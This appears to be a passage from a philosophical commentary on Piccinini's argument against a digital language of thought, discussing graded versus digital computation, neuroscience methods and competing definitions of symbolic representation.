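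Whether a system is digital or graded also depends less on its parts than the argument may suggest. Piccinini counts language models as nonclassical because their activations vary continuously, even though they run on digital chips. A graded system can therefore run on digital parts. A digital system can also run on graded parts, as electronic logic gates do by treating a range of voltages as a single state.

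One anonymous reader also objected that the methods of neuroscience might miss a classical architecture even if there were one. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied standard methods, such as removing single parts and analysing the timing of signals, to a simulated microprocessor, and failed to recover its known organisation. Piccinini replies that engineers had already worked out the same chip's organisation by tracing its transistors, so finer methods can succeed, and that there is no reason to believe in a classical architecture until somebody finds evidence of one. This is a reasonable rule about the burden of proof, but "ruled out" is still too strong, because finding nothing is weak evidence when the search would probably have missed a classical architecture anyway.

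Defenders of the language of thought can also accept most of the argument and keep their theory. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues endorse a computational version of the theory, and Piccinini says it is unclear whether they also want digits. He disagrees with them more about their six marks, and holds that even all six together would not make a format language-like. People and some animals choose the other cup when shown that one of two is empty, but a simple network could make that choice without a symbol for "or" or "not". Nina Kazanina and David Poeppel (2023) argue that the cells rats use for navigation already provide everything that symbols require. Piccinini thinks this would make the language of thought hypothesis trivial, since ordinary neural codes would then count as a language.

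Aydede's definition does not require sentence-like representations to be digital, because graded vectors can also have recoverable parts that a system's operations respond to. Dropping this requirement also removes the prediction that symbols can be interchanged without error, because graded symbols, unlike exact ones, should interfere with their neighbours, as limitivists expect. Researchers could test this in people by recording the neurons that encode a word's role as sentences include more participants, and checking whether listeners confuse the participants with the most similar codes.
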